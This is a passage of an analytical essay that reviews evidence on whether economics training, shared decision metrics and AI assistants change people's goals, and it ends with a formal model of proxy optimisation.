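To count as a change in goals, a change in choices must persist, carry over to other decisions and survive reflection. Rubinstein, Brosig and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues measured choices on a single occasion, and the ice cream experiment compared single choices, so these studies show only that choices changed. The retirement question comes closest to testing persistence, and most of the formula's effect on economics students had disappeared by the time they answered it.

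The word searches come closer to testing carry-over, because an activity in one task affected a decision in another. But they involved no calculation, and the second task followed immediately. DeVoe and Pfeffer have studied calculation itself, testing whether working out an hourly wage makes people less willing to volunteer. Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014) studied whether a calculating frame of mind affects how people treat others.

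An effect of this sort could still have several causes. Suppose Ellen works out that she earns £30 an hour and then turns down an afternoon at a food bank. Her beliefs may have changed, because she has learned that four hours there would cost her £120 in lost overtime. The figure may simply be on her mind, in which case she might accept the following week. Or she may have begun to resent any hour she isn't paid for. To identify this resentment as the cause, researchers would have to ask her again weeks later, without mentioning wages, at a time when she had no paid work to give up. They could also check whether she had become less willing to spend unpaid hours with her friends.

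Nobody in the layoff survey or the hotel experiment learned how the form of the question had affected other people and then got to choose again. Researchers could easily run such a test by showing students the formula, letting them answer, and then showing them the table. A student who switched from 100 workers to 144 would be treating her first answer as a mistake. If she stayed at 100, she might put profit first, or she might be defending her first answer. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by asking another group the same questions in the opposite order.

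## Whether training in formal methods has lasting effects on values

Students of economics and business are better subjects for studying lasting effects than people in brief experiments, because they practise optimisation for months or years and many go on to use it at work. But they also chose their courses. In Rubinstein's layoff survey, economics students maximised profit more often than mathematics students did. Their training may explain the difference, or people who already cared about profit may have been more likely to enrol in economics, which would be a selection effect.

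A single comparison of two groups of students can't separate the effect of training from selection, meaning differences in who chooses the subject. Suppose 60% of economics students and 70% of other students give to a charity. If the same gap existed when they arrived at university, selection explains all of it. If both groups started at 70%, something at university changed the economics students, though it could have been their friends rather than their lectures.

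### The gap between economics students and others

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993), students at Cornell University played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players each chose in private whether to cooperate or defect. They got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. Defecting earned a player an extra dollar whatever the other did, but both players earned more if both cooperated than if both defected.

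Economics students defected in 60.4% of their choices, compared with 38.8% for other students. Economics classes had more men, and men defected more often, but a gap of about 17 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, year of study and the version of the game.

Expecting others to defect doesn't seem to fully explain why economics students defect more often than other students. Researchers asked students what they would do if they knew their partner was going to cooperate. Of 31 students in an advanced economics course, 58% said they would defect, compared with 34% of students from other subjects.

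In one version of the game, players could promise each other to cooperate, although nobody could enforce the promise. The gap between economics students and other students then almost vanished, with 28.6% of economics students and 25.9% of the others defecting. A student who cared only about money would have promised and then defected. Most economics students evidently cared about keeping their word, and they may have defected in the other versions because they saw the game as an exercise in maximising a payoff.

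One of Frank and colleagues' two pieces of evidence that training was partly responsible for economics students' higher defection rates was a comparison of students at different stages of university. When players could not make promises, defection among students of other subjects was 53.7% in the first two years and 40.2% in the last two, compared with 73.7% and 70.0% among economics students. Other students seemed to become more cooperative as they got older, while economics students hardly changed. But the older and younger students were different people, and the less cooperative ones may have been more likely to stay in economics.

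The second piece of evidence came from students who answered questions about two dilemmas in September and again in December. In one, a supplier ships ten computers to a business but bills it for nine. In the other, someone finds an envelope containing $100 and the owner's address. For each, students estimated how likely other people were to be honest and how likely they would be themselves. Some of the students were taught by an economics lecturer who heavily emphasised the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive can discourage cooperation. Others had an economics lecturer who emphasised this material less. More of the first lecturer's students moved towards less honest answers than did the second's, and the second's moved further than a class studying astronomy.

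The two economics classes had given almost identical answers in September, so selection is an unlikely explanation for the later difference between them. But the lecturers may have differed in many other ways, and the dilemmas were hypothetical. Half the questions also asked what other people would do, so part of the change was in students' beliefs about others. Frank and colleagues consider their evidence for an effect of training much less compelling than their evidence that economics students differ from other students.

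### What students do with their own money

In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) objected that surveys and games might not reflect how economics students really behave. They dropped envelopes of cash in classrooms and found that people returned more of those left in economics classes than in other classes. But they could not tell who had picked up each envelope, so the result is weak evidence about whether a course had changed anyone.

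A better test came from the University of Zurich, where every student had to decide each semester whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, obtained the records of almost 97,000 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

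Most of that gap existed before training began. First-year students made their first decision before attending any lectures, and 68.0% of those enrolled in economics or business gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students. After about two years, the economics and business students chose which of the two subjects to specialise in. Among those whose earlier decisions were on record, 73% of the future economics specialists had given during the first stage of their studies, as had 61% of the future business specialists. The low average therefore came almost entirely from students who later chose business.

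To test for an effect of training, Frey and Meier compared each student's decisions about whether to give with the same student's earlier ones. This comparison removes fixed differences between people, such as a generous character, and uses only the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. Among them, an extra semester of economics had no reliable effect beyond that of an extra semester in any subject. Doctoral students in economics and business, who had the most training, gave about as often as doctoral students in other fields (61.3% against 60.6%).

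Without this adjustment, business students seemed to become less generous later in their degree. Veterinary students showed a drop of similar size, which theories of self-interest are unlikely to explain.

The gifts were small, about $7 for both funds, and some students may have ticked the same boxes every semester without thinking. The records also start too late to rule out an earlier influence. Students from secondary schools that specialised in economics were 3.9 percentage points less likely to give. Frey and Meier point out that this could reflect either what those schools taught or who went to them.

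### One semester of microeconomics

Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, followed students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst through one semester. Four classes were taking intermediate microeconomics, which the researchers chose because it exposes undergraduates most intensively to models of fully rational, self-interested people. A class in nutrition and metabolism served as the control group.

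The four economics classes had the same entry requirements and description in the enrolment system, but their content differed. Two used standard textbooks. A third, taught online, added material on social preferences (people's concerns for fairness and the welfare of others). The fourth used a textbook by two of the researchers, Samuel Bowles and Simon Halliday, with behavioural experiments and a good deal about social preferences. If portraying people as selfish makes students selfish, the standard courses should have had the larger effect.

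Of the 295 students enrolled in the five classes, 207 completed an online survey at both the start and the end of the semester. They played two games for real money. In a dictator game, which in this study involved charities, a player decides how much of a sum to give away, and the recipient has no say. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, who receives a larger amount and decides how much to send back. The first player's decision measured generosity, and the second player's measured reciprocity. The students also earned money for correctly guessing how others would play, and their guesses showed whether they had come to expect more selfishness.

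The researchers compared the change among economics students with the change among nutrition students. To use invented figures, suppose economics students gave away $4.00 in September and $3.50 in December, while nutrition students gave away $5.00 and then $4.50. The economics students would be less generous at both times, but the estimated effect of the course would be zero because giving fell by $0.50 in both groups. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had studied economics.

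Girardi and colleagues found that taking an economics course had no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on their beliefs about other people's self-interest, whatever the course covered. The economics students were already much more favourable to markets, slightly further to the right and slightly less generous when the course began, so those differences reflected who had enrolled.

A null result is informative only about effects large enough for the study to detect. *Does Economics Make you Selfish?*, a set of slides by Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2019), analyzes 202 students, 156 of them in economics. The slides give a standard error of 0.13 standard deviations for one question about immigration. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 0.36 standard deviations.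 If donations typically varied by $3 around their average, that would be about $1.10. A study this precise would miss an effect half that size about seven times in ten. The estimates from the games may have been more or less precise than the one for the immigration question, so this is only a rough guide, but the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Only the answers about immigration appeared to change. Economics students became less opposed to banning immigrants who would not improve current residents' quality of life. Their answers shifted by 0.33 standard deviations, though most still disagreed with the ban. A study that asks many questions is likely to show a change on one of them by chance, and after adjusting for this, the shift was not significant at the usual threshold.

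Girardi (2024) suggests in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that one course may not influence students deeply enough to change their values. Students may also understand that a model of self-interest is a simplification, or learn from the same course that markets depend on honesty and respect for other people's property. According to the blog review *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (2023), the Amherst department is well known for unconventional economics. It may attract students who resist the standard model, and its lecturers may teach even a standard textbook in an unusual way.

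Longer training may have more effect. In *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) followed more than 900 students in three successive intakes of a bachelor's programme in business and economics. Over time, these students became less prosocial (roughly, less concerned with benefiting others) than a comparable control group. Younger students changed more, and the effects varied between specialisms such as accounting, finance and economics. In an earlier version, *Isolating Nature from Nurture*, Sundemo and Löfgren (2022) report that students with more prosocial attitudes also gave more to charity in a game with real money, so the attitudes students reported were related to how they behaved.

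Among the student studies, this is the best evidence that training can change goals, because the researchers measured values directly and over years. But the programme combined economics with business, and students who spend years together also share friends, internships and plans for well-paid careers.

### Judges after an economics course

Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of US federal judges attended a course at the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges. According to In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*, the course lasted two to three weeks, and its attendees included Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, later a leading liberal and a leading conservative on the Supreme Court. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied whether the course changed the judges' decisions.

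The Intercept (2018) reported that the researchers matched the institute's attendance records to 380,000 circuit court cases and 1 million criminal sentences. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, so a judge who had always been conservative would not count as evidence of an effect. Selection bias was also limited because the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds, often had more applicants than places, and admitted people in the order they applied.

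After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed harsher sentences. Their votes against labour and environmental agencies rose suddenly, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that judges chose to attend when their views were already gradually shifting. In a working paper, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) also report that the results held when they adjusted for factors that predicted when a judge would attend.

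An early version of the study (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2017) found that judges who had taken the course imposed sentences 20% longer, or about ten months, after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom over sentences in *United States v. Booker* in 2005. Even the most recent participants had finished the course several years earlier, so this looks like a lasting effect. However, nobody was taking the course around 2005, so this comparison is between judges who had attended and judges who had not, which makes selection harder to exclude.

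Ash and colleagues think economics was especially effective in persuading judges because it is a rigorous social science. Persuasion can work by changing beliefs rather than goals. For example, the phrase "optimal deterrence" spread through the trained judges' opinions. It refers to the idea that courts should set penalties with their effect on future crime in mind. If a criminal has a 10% chance of being caught, a 50-month sentence means 5 months in prison on average, and a 60-month sentence means 6. A judge who has always wanted less crime may add the ten months because he now believes criminals respond to this average, even though his goal hasn't changed.

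A change in her goals would be visible only if she stayed severe after she stopped believing in deterrence, which can't be tested with the court records. The records also don't show whether she had become less generous outside court.

### Managers with business degrees

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, followed firms in the United States and Denmark after a chief executive with a business degree replaced one without. They measured pay and the labour share, the part of the value a firm produces that goes to its workers. Compared with other firms, the following changes occurred within five years:

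| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 6% lower | 3% lower |
| Labour share | 5 percentage points lower | 3 percentage points lower |
| Return on assets | 1.6 percentage points higher | 1.5 percentage points higher |

Output, investment, employment and productivity were unaffected. If an American firm produces $100 million of value a year and pays its workers $65 million, a 5-point fall in the workers' share moves $5 million a year from them to others, mostly the firm's owners.

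Pay and the labour share in these firms had not been following a different trend before the appointment, which suggests that the firms were not hiring business graduates because they were in trouble and already planned to cut pay. The researchers also looked only at cases in which the previous chief executive had retired or, in Denmark, died, because the timing of these changes depends less on the firm's plans. The results were similar. In the United States, they used the fact that boards with more MBA graduates were more likely to pick a business graduate when a chief executive retired. This gave similar results, though such a board might also favour lower pay whoever the chief executive is.

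Acemoglu and colleagues then examined what happened when events abroad changed demand for a firm's exports. In Denmark, a 10% rise in value added per worker raised wages by 1.7% under managers without business degrees, but did not raise them under business graduates. When exports fell, both kinds of manager behaved alike, presumably because wages are hard to cut. Business graduates therefore seem to lower pay mainly by keeping gains that other managers would share with workers.

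The researchers attribute this to what business schools teach. Students learned from textbooks that managers should maximise shareholder value, and a fashion for lean companies encouraged them to look for costs to cut. In annual reports, business graduates emphasised both ideas more than their predecessors had.

People who choose business school may already be less willing to share profits. In a working paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) addressed this by using the influence of role models on what young Danes chose to study. Some people take a business degree only because someone they look up to did, which might have little to do with how they feel about sharing profits. The results indicated that the degree itself affected profit sharing. The method works only if the role models had no other effect on how their admirers later ran a firm, but someone who imitates a businessman's choice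 of degree may also imitate how he treats his workers.

A manager who lowers wages may still care about workers. She may have learned that her job is to serve shareholders, as a defence lawyer learns to serve a client she dislikes. She may also gain from lower wages herself, since managers with business degrees earn more. If her view of her duty is the cause, she might still be generous with her own money, and she might share profits if she ran a cooperative. If she refused to share them even there, a change in her goals would be more plausible.

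### Why the professionals changed and most students did not

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Training | What researchers measured | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Meier | Degree in economics or business | Small gifts to student funds | None found |
| Girardi and colleagues | One semester of microeconomics | Games for money, policy views | None found on self-interest |
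| Sundemo and Löfgren | Degree in business and economics | Prosocial values | Less prosocial |
| Ash and colleagues | Course of two to three weeks | Rulings and sentences | More rulings against agencies, harsher sentences |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Business degree | Workers' pay | Lower pay |

Length of exposure could explain why Sundemo and Löfgren found a change over a degree while Girardi and colleagues found none over a semester, but something else must matter too. The Zurich students also studied for years without becoming reliably less generous, and the judges changed after a few weeks.

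If economics courses change students' values, the content is a more likely cause than the formal method. Besides teaching a method for making the best choice, the courses make claims about people, such as that they pursue their own interests. In a laboratory experiment, Ifcher and Zarghamee gave randomly chosen participants brief economics lessons before they played games for money. A lesson that covered the assumption of self-interest and strategic thinking moved participants towards the choices a self-interested player would make. Because the lessons were randomly assigned, the effect can't be explained by who chooses to study economics, but participants played soon after the lesson and may have taken it as a hint about how to play. In their slides, Girardi and colleagues suggest that such effects may be temporary, which would fit their finding that a semester-long course had no discernible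 effect, whether or not it included material on social preferences.

The professionals' training also applied to the decisions they made. A course on the costs of regulation gives a judge a reason to rule differently in her next case about an environmental agency, but it gives a student no reason to withhold money from a charity. A judge could accept every argument in the course and remain as generous at home, and a student whose generosity didn't change after a semester of economics might well give harsher sentences if she became a judge. The findings don't conflict, because nobody tested the judges with a dictator game or asked the Amherst students to sentence anyone.

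On this reading, the professional studies mainly show changes in people's beliefs about what works and what their job requires. The fall in prosocial values that Sundemo and Löfgren report is harder to explain this way, though some students may have come to think that helping others does less good than they had supposed.

### Separating the method from the teaching around it

None of these studies isolates the effect of a formal decision procedure. The judges learned arguments about deterrence and regulation, and the managers learned whose interests a firm should serve. Either lesson could change a decision without any calculation. A business school that taught students to maximise the joint welfare of workers and owners could use much of the same mathematics and still recommend higher pay.

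Two findings count against the idea that the method itself is responsible. At Zurich, students who specialised in economics learned the theory most intensively, yet they gave about as often as students of other subjects. In Denmark, Acemoglu and colleagues found that managers with only economics degrees had no similar effect on pay. If practice at optimisation made people care less about others, the effect should have appeared in both groups. The Danish result would be weaker evidence if few managers had such degrees, since their effect on pay would then be hard to measure.

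Students can pass an exam on optimisation without ever using it to decide how to live. The people in Nguyen's examples looked at a score every day and judged their own success by it, but nobody recorded how often the students, judges or managers applied a formal procedure to their own choices. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that learning a method changes people than against the claim that living by one does.

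A more direct test would give new employees the same facts and the same instructions about whose interests to serve, and randomly assign half of them to use scoring sheets for a year or two. It would then compare the two groups while neither used the sheets.

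## Whether a method shared by many people changes what they pursue together

Someone who uses a scoring sheet alone can change its weights at any time, but a committee member who wants to change a shared sheet has to persuade the other members first. The aims a group's decisions serve over the years can therefore change while each member's goals stay the same.

Suppose ten people at a charitable foundation choose which job-training schemes to fund. All ten care about how many clients find work and about how the schemes treat them. The foundation then introduces a form that ranks schemes by cost per client placed in a job. A member who thinks the cheapest scheme humiliates its clients has nowhere to write this, and if she raises it, the chair can reply that it isn't one of the criteria. The minutes record only the costs, so later members never learn of her objection. Each year two of the original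 members leave, and their replacements are good at estimating costs and care about little else. After three years, the foundation's goals have changed even though no individual's have, because six of the ten members are new and would vote for the cheapest scheme even without the form.

Selection is one way a group's aims change, whereas in studies of students it can make a course look as if it changed people when it did not.

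### The economic style in Washington

In *Thinking Like an Economist* (2022), the sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman argues that a shared way of reasoning put efficiency ahead of equality and rights in US policy. She summarises the argument in *The Limits of “Thinking like an Economist”*. This way of reasoning, which she calls the economic style, uses ideas from microeconomics, such as incentives and trade-offs, and simple models that weigh costs against benefits. It spread through the federal government between the 1960s and the 1980s. Berman thinks it promotes particular values, above all efficiency, though many people regard it as neutral.

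Analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, helped bring the style to Washington when they joined the Defense Department in the early 1960s. They had officials specify an office's goals, list programmes that might achieve them, estimate what each programme would achieve for its cost, and budget accordingly. According to a review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, President Johnson ordered the rest of his administration to adopt the system, but agencies never fully embraced it. Congress still based its new budget office on the same style of reasoning and universities taught it to future officials, and both the office and the training outlasted the procedure.

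The other group were economists who studied particular industries. Their influence was greatest in antitrust, the law on monopolies and mergers, which had previously served several purposes, including protecting small businesses and preventing concentrations of power. In an interview with Roberts (2022), *Elizabeth Popp Berman on the “economic style of thinking”*, Berman says courts in the 1950s and 1960s broke up companies for holding as little as 5% of a region's supermarkets. During the 1970s the Supreme Court wrote the economists' view into case law, and efficiency became in effect the only permitted consideration. Lawyers could still worry about a large company's political influence, but raising that concern no longer helped them win cases.

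Most of the people behind these changes were centrist Democrats who wanted government programmes to work better, but Berman thinks the style weakened their party's older arguments. Advocates of national health insurance had called medical care a right and had wanted to cover everyone. If efficiency is the test, it makes more sense to cover only people who can't afford care and to charge patients part of the cost.

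### From healthy air to affordable air

The change is clearest in air pollution policy. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 around the idea that Americans have a right to healthy air. Its drafters left costs out of important parts of the Act because they expected industry to use cost arguments to delay action. Some also believed that strict limits would force companies to invent cleaner technology.

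The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first set the limit for ozone at 0.08 parts per million. After protests from industry, officials under President Carter reconsidered it:

| Source of the figure | Ozone limit (parts per million) |
|---|---|
| Original standard | 0.08 |
| EPA administrator's proposal | 0.10 |
| EPA planning office | 0.15 |
| White House review group | 0.16 |
| Final standard | 0.12 |

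The review group's staff had looked at costs but not at benefits. Officials in the EPA's air office objected that the law forbade them to consider costs at all. Both sides asked the White House science office for support, and it suggested that anything from 0.10 to 0.16 would be appropriate. Senator Edmund Muskie, the main author of the Act, scolded the officials responsible for the final figure because they had considered costs.

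The limit became looser after officials who cared about costs began taking part in the decision. This could have happened without anyone in the dispute changing their goals. Muskie and the air office still wanted healthy air whatever it cost.

President Reagan then went further, according to Berman's account, quoted in Fontaine (2023), *Elizabeth Popp Berman, Thinking like an Economist*. Agencies had been comparing the cost-effectiveness of different ways to reach a goal, but now they had to show that a new regulation's benefits outweighed its costs, unless the law forbade such a test.

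Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule would save 50 lives a year and factories could comply with equipment costing either $200 million or $150 million. An official who compares cost-effectiveness chooses the cheaper equipment and saves the 50 lives. An official whose rule must pass a full cost-benefit test also has to put a price on a life. At $2 million each, the lives are worth $100 million, which is less than either type of equipment costs, so she drops the rule. At $4 million each, they are worth $200 million and she keeps it. The full cost-benefit test can therefore lead officials to give up the goal of saving those lives, whereas cost-effectiveness analysis helps them choose how to pursue it.

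The older aim survived in the statute. *Cost v. Benefit* (Clement, 2001) describes a case in which the EPA told the Supreme Court that the Act still prohibited it from considering costs when it set national air standards, and the Court agreed. The text of a law can therefore preserve an aim that has lost support among the people who apply it, much as the foundation could have kept the treatment of clients on its form.

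### The costs that earlier rules ignored

The Cato Institute's reviewer replies that "to ignore costs is to ignore reality". Money that a company or government spends on cleaner air can't be spent on anything else, including other ways to save lives. Even Berman acknowledges that officials chose the original ozone limit hastily and with little technical justification.

Cost-benefit analysis does not always favour industry, either. The Reagan administration at first intended to allow more lead in petrol, but after seeing a cost-benefit analysis it tightened the limit instead. If the administration already cared about people's health but had underestimated the harm from lead, the analysis changed its beliefs and served a goal it already had.

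Economists also argue that fees or tradable permits can often meet an environmental target for less money, and *Cleaning Up the Environment* explains how. Suppose two power stations must each cut 10 tonnes of pollution, at a cost of $100 a tonne for one and $500 a tonne for the other. Together they spend $6,000. If they can trade permits, the first can cut all 20 tonnes for $2,000 and sell its spare permits to the second. Congress adopted this approach for acid rain in 1990. Berman says the programme succeeded in many ways, though she thinks it reflected a narrower view of what government could do. In this case, the economic method mostly served an aim that legislators had already set.

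Donald Boudreaux, who reviewed the book for EconLib, agrees with Berman that rejecting policies whose costs exceed their benefits is a value judgement. In Cafe Hayek's *A Review of Elizabeth Popp Berman’s “Thinking Like an Economist”* (2023), he denies that this judgement is dubious or conflicts with liberal and democratic norms. He therefore does not defend the test as neutral, and he disagrees with Berman partly about whether efficiency deserves the weight it is given.

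It is also hard to know how much the economists caused. Furman (2022), in *The Quants in the Room*, doubts that they have as much power as they think. According to another article from the Cato Institute, his examples include their failure to get a carbon tax through Congress. Berman thinks wider political and economic changes caused much of the Democrats' move to the centre, and that economic reasoning made the shift last by building it into offices, rules and habits.

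Reagan's record suggests that the method's influence had limits. His administration expanded the economics offices that favoured weaker antitrust enforcement and sharply cut those that tried to make social programmes more cost-effective. Berman concludes that economic reasoning constrained Democrats, while Republicans used it strategically. If so, the shared method had the most effect on the aims of people who felt bound by its results. But her evidence is the history of one country, and nobody can observe what would have happened there without the economists.

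### Choosing the common unit

Before an agency can compare lives with dollars, somebody has to express both in one unit. Sociologists call this commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric, and study it as a form of power as well as a technique. Whoever chooses the unit affects which differences count. Refusing to choose one, for example by calling clean air a right, is also a political act.

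The New Republic gives the example of Mansfield bars, which stop a car from sliding under the back of a lorry in a crash. A proposal to require them had already failed one cost-benefit test when the Ford administration reconsidered it in 1974. Officials valued a life at $200,000, based mostly on lost income, and it failed again. When the Clinton administration considered the bars in 1996, officials valued a life at about $3 million, based mostly on the extra pay that people get for risky manual work and on surveys of what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. Even after allowing for inflation, a rule that cost $1 million for each life saved would fail at the 1974 value and pass at the 1996 value, so officials could care equally about road deaths in both years and reach opposite decisions.

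People sometimes reject a measure that offends them. Berman says that valuing lives by future earnings never caught on widely because it implied that a retired person's life was worth nothing. This supports neutrality, since people rejected the measure because of values they already held. But she also says that analysts have resisted giving extra weight to costs that fall on poor people, usually on the grounds that this would be political and should be left to politicians. Once everyone in an agency uses the same assumptions, even an official who thinks one of them is ridiculous finds it hard to change it.

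### More alike, or further apart

If Nguyen is right about value capture, people who share a metric should come to want more similar things. Law schools with different missions reorganised themselves around one ranking formula, and antitrust lawyers who had several purposes had to limit their arguments to one of them. A metric is also easy to pass on. A new member of the foundation can learn "lowest cost per job" in a minute and apply it exactly as her predecessor did.

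The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect the opposite in some cases. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that people optimise the details of their lives but inherit their most abstract goals from their culture. Someone planning a journey looks for the best route, but her culture has taught her what counts as a drawback and which rules to obey. Hanson thinks modern people follow fewer rituals and specific customs than people once did, and work out more of their behaviour from abstract aims.

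Abstract aims are harder to copy than rituals. A child can copy a ritual by watching it, but to learn "be fair" she has to infer the aim from particular things people do, and her brother may infer something different. Suppose each copy of an aim differs from the one it was copied from by about 1 unit in a random direction. The total error grows with the square root of the number of copies, so after 25 copies in a chain the aim is typically about 5 units from the original. If each learner instead averages 25 independent impressions, the error at each step falls to 0.2 and the total to about 1. Hanson accepts that errors may cancel out in this way, but he thinks people often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events, and averaging impressions from the same source doesn't help much.

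He grants that drift might have been worse without abstraction. In a fast-changing world, specific goals go out of date before people can inherit new ones, and abstract goals adapt better. He gives no measurements, so his post does not establish which effect is larger.

Both predictions can hold because people can share a metric without sharing an abstract aim. The foundation's members might all rank schemes by cost per job and still disagree about why they want to create jobs. One might want to reduce poverty, another to reduce public spending, and their successors might infer some other purpose from the files. Their choices would be more alike than before even though their goals had moved further apart. Researchers who measured only the choices would conclude that the form had brought the members' values together.

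### AI assistants as a shared aid

A great many people now consult the same few AI assistants about their decisions, so a slight emphasis in the answers could push all these people in the same direction. An AI assistant is not a formal decision procedure, though, because it doesn't use a fixed rule to turn stated aims into a choice.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 American adults. Each participant wrote advice on three real dilemmas and answered part of a values questionnaire after each. One dilemma was about taking a better-paid job in another city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people reason without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. Nobody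 used AI for the first or third dilemma.

In the questionnaire, participants rated from 1 to 6 how closely they resembled various portraits. From the answers, the researchers calculated how much weight each person gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

| System | Shift towards personal values, compared with readers |
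|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points |
| Claude | 0.38 points |
| Gemini | 0.31 points |

These shifts are between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations. After the third dilemma, the differences from the readers ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. In the job experiments, students' ratings also moved while they were choosing and soon moved back. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the participants' own success and status, and they did not report caring much less about others. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, which may explain part of the shift.

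Each system gave different people very similar replies about the same dilemma, far more similar than what the people typed. But Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in how people ranked their values or in the advice they gave. After the third dilemma, people who had talked to an assistant did vary less in how sharply they distinguished important values from unimportant ones. Two people can become more alike in this respect and still have opposite priorities. For example, one person might rate success 2 points above tradition while another rates it 0.5 points below. If they move to 1 point above and 1 point below, their gaps become the same size, but they still disagree about which value matters more.

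The study was small for detecting changes in spread, so it could have missed a modest convergence. The comparison group had also read AI-written text, so the comparison would not reveal any influence that reading and conversation share. Finally, one conversation of about ten minutes is a poor guide to the effects of years of use.

A chatbot told to persuade people had a more lasting effect. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for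 strictness when it was below.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings in the leniency cases fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people with strictness cases, ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations, and participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

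Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people give them again, and the chatbot also pushed ratings that way. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this tendency as the explanation. However, the effect barely carried over to participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers, which shifted slightly at first but showed no overall difference after two weeks. The title refers to moral values, but the study measured ratings of particular cases. A participant might have changed a rating because they remembered a good argument about that manager, without changing their view of favouritism.

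The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ones up, which would tend to make people's judgements more alike, but it did so only because the researchers told it to. Other instructions might make judgements differ more. Rahman and colleagues found no lasting shift after a conversation without a persuasive aim, so the instructions may matter more than whether many people use the same system. However, the two studies measured different things, and neither followed people who rely on an assistant every day.

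In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) draws on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions to distinguish two ways in which relying on AI for such decisions could change a person's life. In conversion, something overrides her judgement and moves her to a new way of valuing things. In drift, she enters a new life through inertia or a series of small steps, without noticing how committed she has become. The argument is conceptual, and Ji presents no data on how often either happens.

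Drift in this sense can happen without value drift. A student who follows an assistant's ranking of degree courses, one application at a time, may become a programmer while still wanting to be a musician. If she comes to want the recommended career for its own sake before she has a chance to question it, Ji would call that conversion. A government department can also drift when its officials keep applying a test that an earlier administration chose, even though none of them has been converted to it.

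## Whether the change is a loss, and by whose goals to judge it

As long as officials' goals stay the same, we can use those goals to judge whether an inherited test has served them badly. But people whose goals have changed may be pleased with results that would once have dismayed them, and then it is unclear whether to judge by their old goals or their new ones.

### Maximising a proxy when goals stay the same

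In his forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse by the standard of what the user cares about. He builds on a model that the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020, in which a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level. True utility depends on all the features, and the proxy on only some. Every feature uses up limited resources, so at some point more of one means less of another.

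In Neth's example, someone cares about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and her true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and her resources limit her to states in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. She does best when x and y are equal. Then 2ˣ = 10, so each is about 3.32 and her total utility is about 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so she maximises happiness alone. Suppose she starts with 3 units of each, which uses 8 + 8 = 16 of her 20 units of resources. She might then move through these states:

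| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first she gains, because she has resources to spare. After that she can get more happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty she gives up adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness. She ends up 1.75 below where she started. If she had started with 2 units of each, worth 4, the same final state would have been a gain of 0.25, though still about 2.4 below the best she could have done.

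Beauty falls to zero because, if she had any left, she could give up a little, put the resources into happiness and raise the proxy further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the general result that every feature the proxy omits falls to its lowest level as the proxy approaches its maximum.

Driving the features that a proxy omits to their minimum does not always do harm. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, x + y can be at most 5, and the proxy is y. Maximising the proxy gives 0 units of x and 5 of y, for a true utility of 10, which is the highest feasible. Neth therefore looks for conditions under which minimising the omitted features does harm.

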